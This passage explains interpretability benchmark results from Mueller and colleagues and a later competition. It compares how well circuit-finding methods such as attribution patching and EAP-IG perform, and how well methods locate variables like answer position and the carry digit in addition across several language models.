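Attribution patching and EAP-IG did far better than random rankings in every column. Exact patching did worse than its approximations in Qwen, which Mueller and colleagues did not expect. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. Self-repair is one reason the individual and combined effects can differ.

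A low distance does not guarantee a small circuit. A method could score 0.02 even if every circuit with less than 2 per cent of the connections was useless, as long as all larger ones matched the model. The score also does not measure whether anyone understands what the connections do.

Jonas and Kording urged neuroscientists to test their methods on systems whose workings they already know. Mueller and colleagues ran such a test on a small network they trained to perform the names task with a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it, which would happen half the time by chance. Attribution patching scored 0.73 and a version of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Exact patching scored only 0.28, so it usually ranked the wrong connection higher.

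In the later competition, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad and colleagues report that combining several rankings and discarding connections with inconsistent effects both worked well, but no method was best in every case. One submission reached a distance of 0.01 for names in Qwen, but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama, where ordinary attribution patching scored 0.09.

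Which submission wins also depends on the aim. A second score uses the area under *f* itself, so it is higher when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The best submission scored 2.43 for names in GPT-2. A circuit can score higher by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Such a circuit is useful for finding what helps the model succeed, but it describes the whole computation poorly.

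### Scores for finding variables

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether methods could find a specific variable. For multiple-choice questions, they proposed that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. If the right answer is fourth in one question and second in another, copying only the position from the second question into the first should make the model give the letter beside the second answer in the first question.

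In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing only the learned directions produced the predicted letter in 91 per cent of tests at the best layer, compared with 68 per cent when replacing the whole vector. The whole vector carries both the position and the letter, so patching it cannot separate them. This is good evidence that the model represents the position separately from the letter, and that researchers can sometimes find a variable if they know what to look for.

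Sparse autoencoder features reached 65 per cent in the same test, while a selection of ordinary coordinates from the vector reached 73 per cent. Across the benchmark, autoencoder features were generally no better than ordinary coordinates. But these tests all concern variables that researchers had proposed in advance, so sparse autoencoders could still be useful for suggesting new ones.

The methods did much worse on addition. To add 17 and 25, people often add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable in the model that represents the carried 1. If they replaced its value with the one from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer, learned directions produced the predicted answer in 65 per cent of tests in Llama and 35 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues regard the Llama result as a faint sign of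 success and the Gemma result as no better than chance.

The models may represent the carry nonlinearly, or they may add without carrying. In the later competition, a nonlinear version of the method also reached 65 per cent in Llama.
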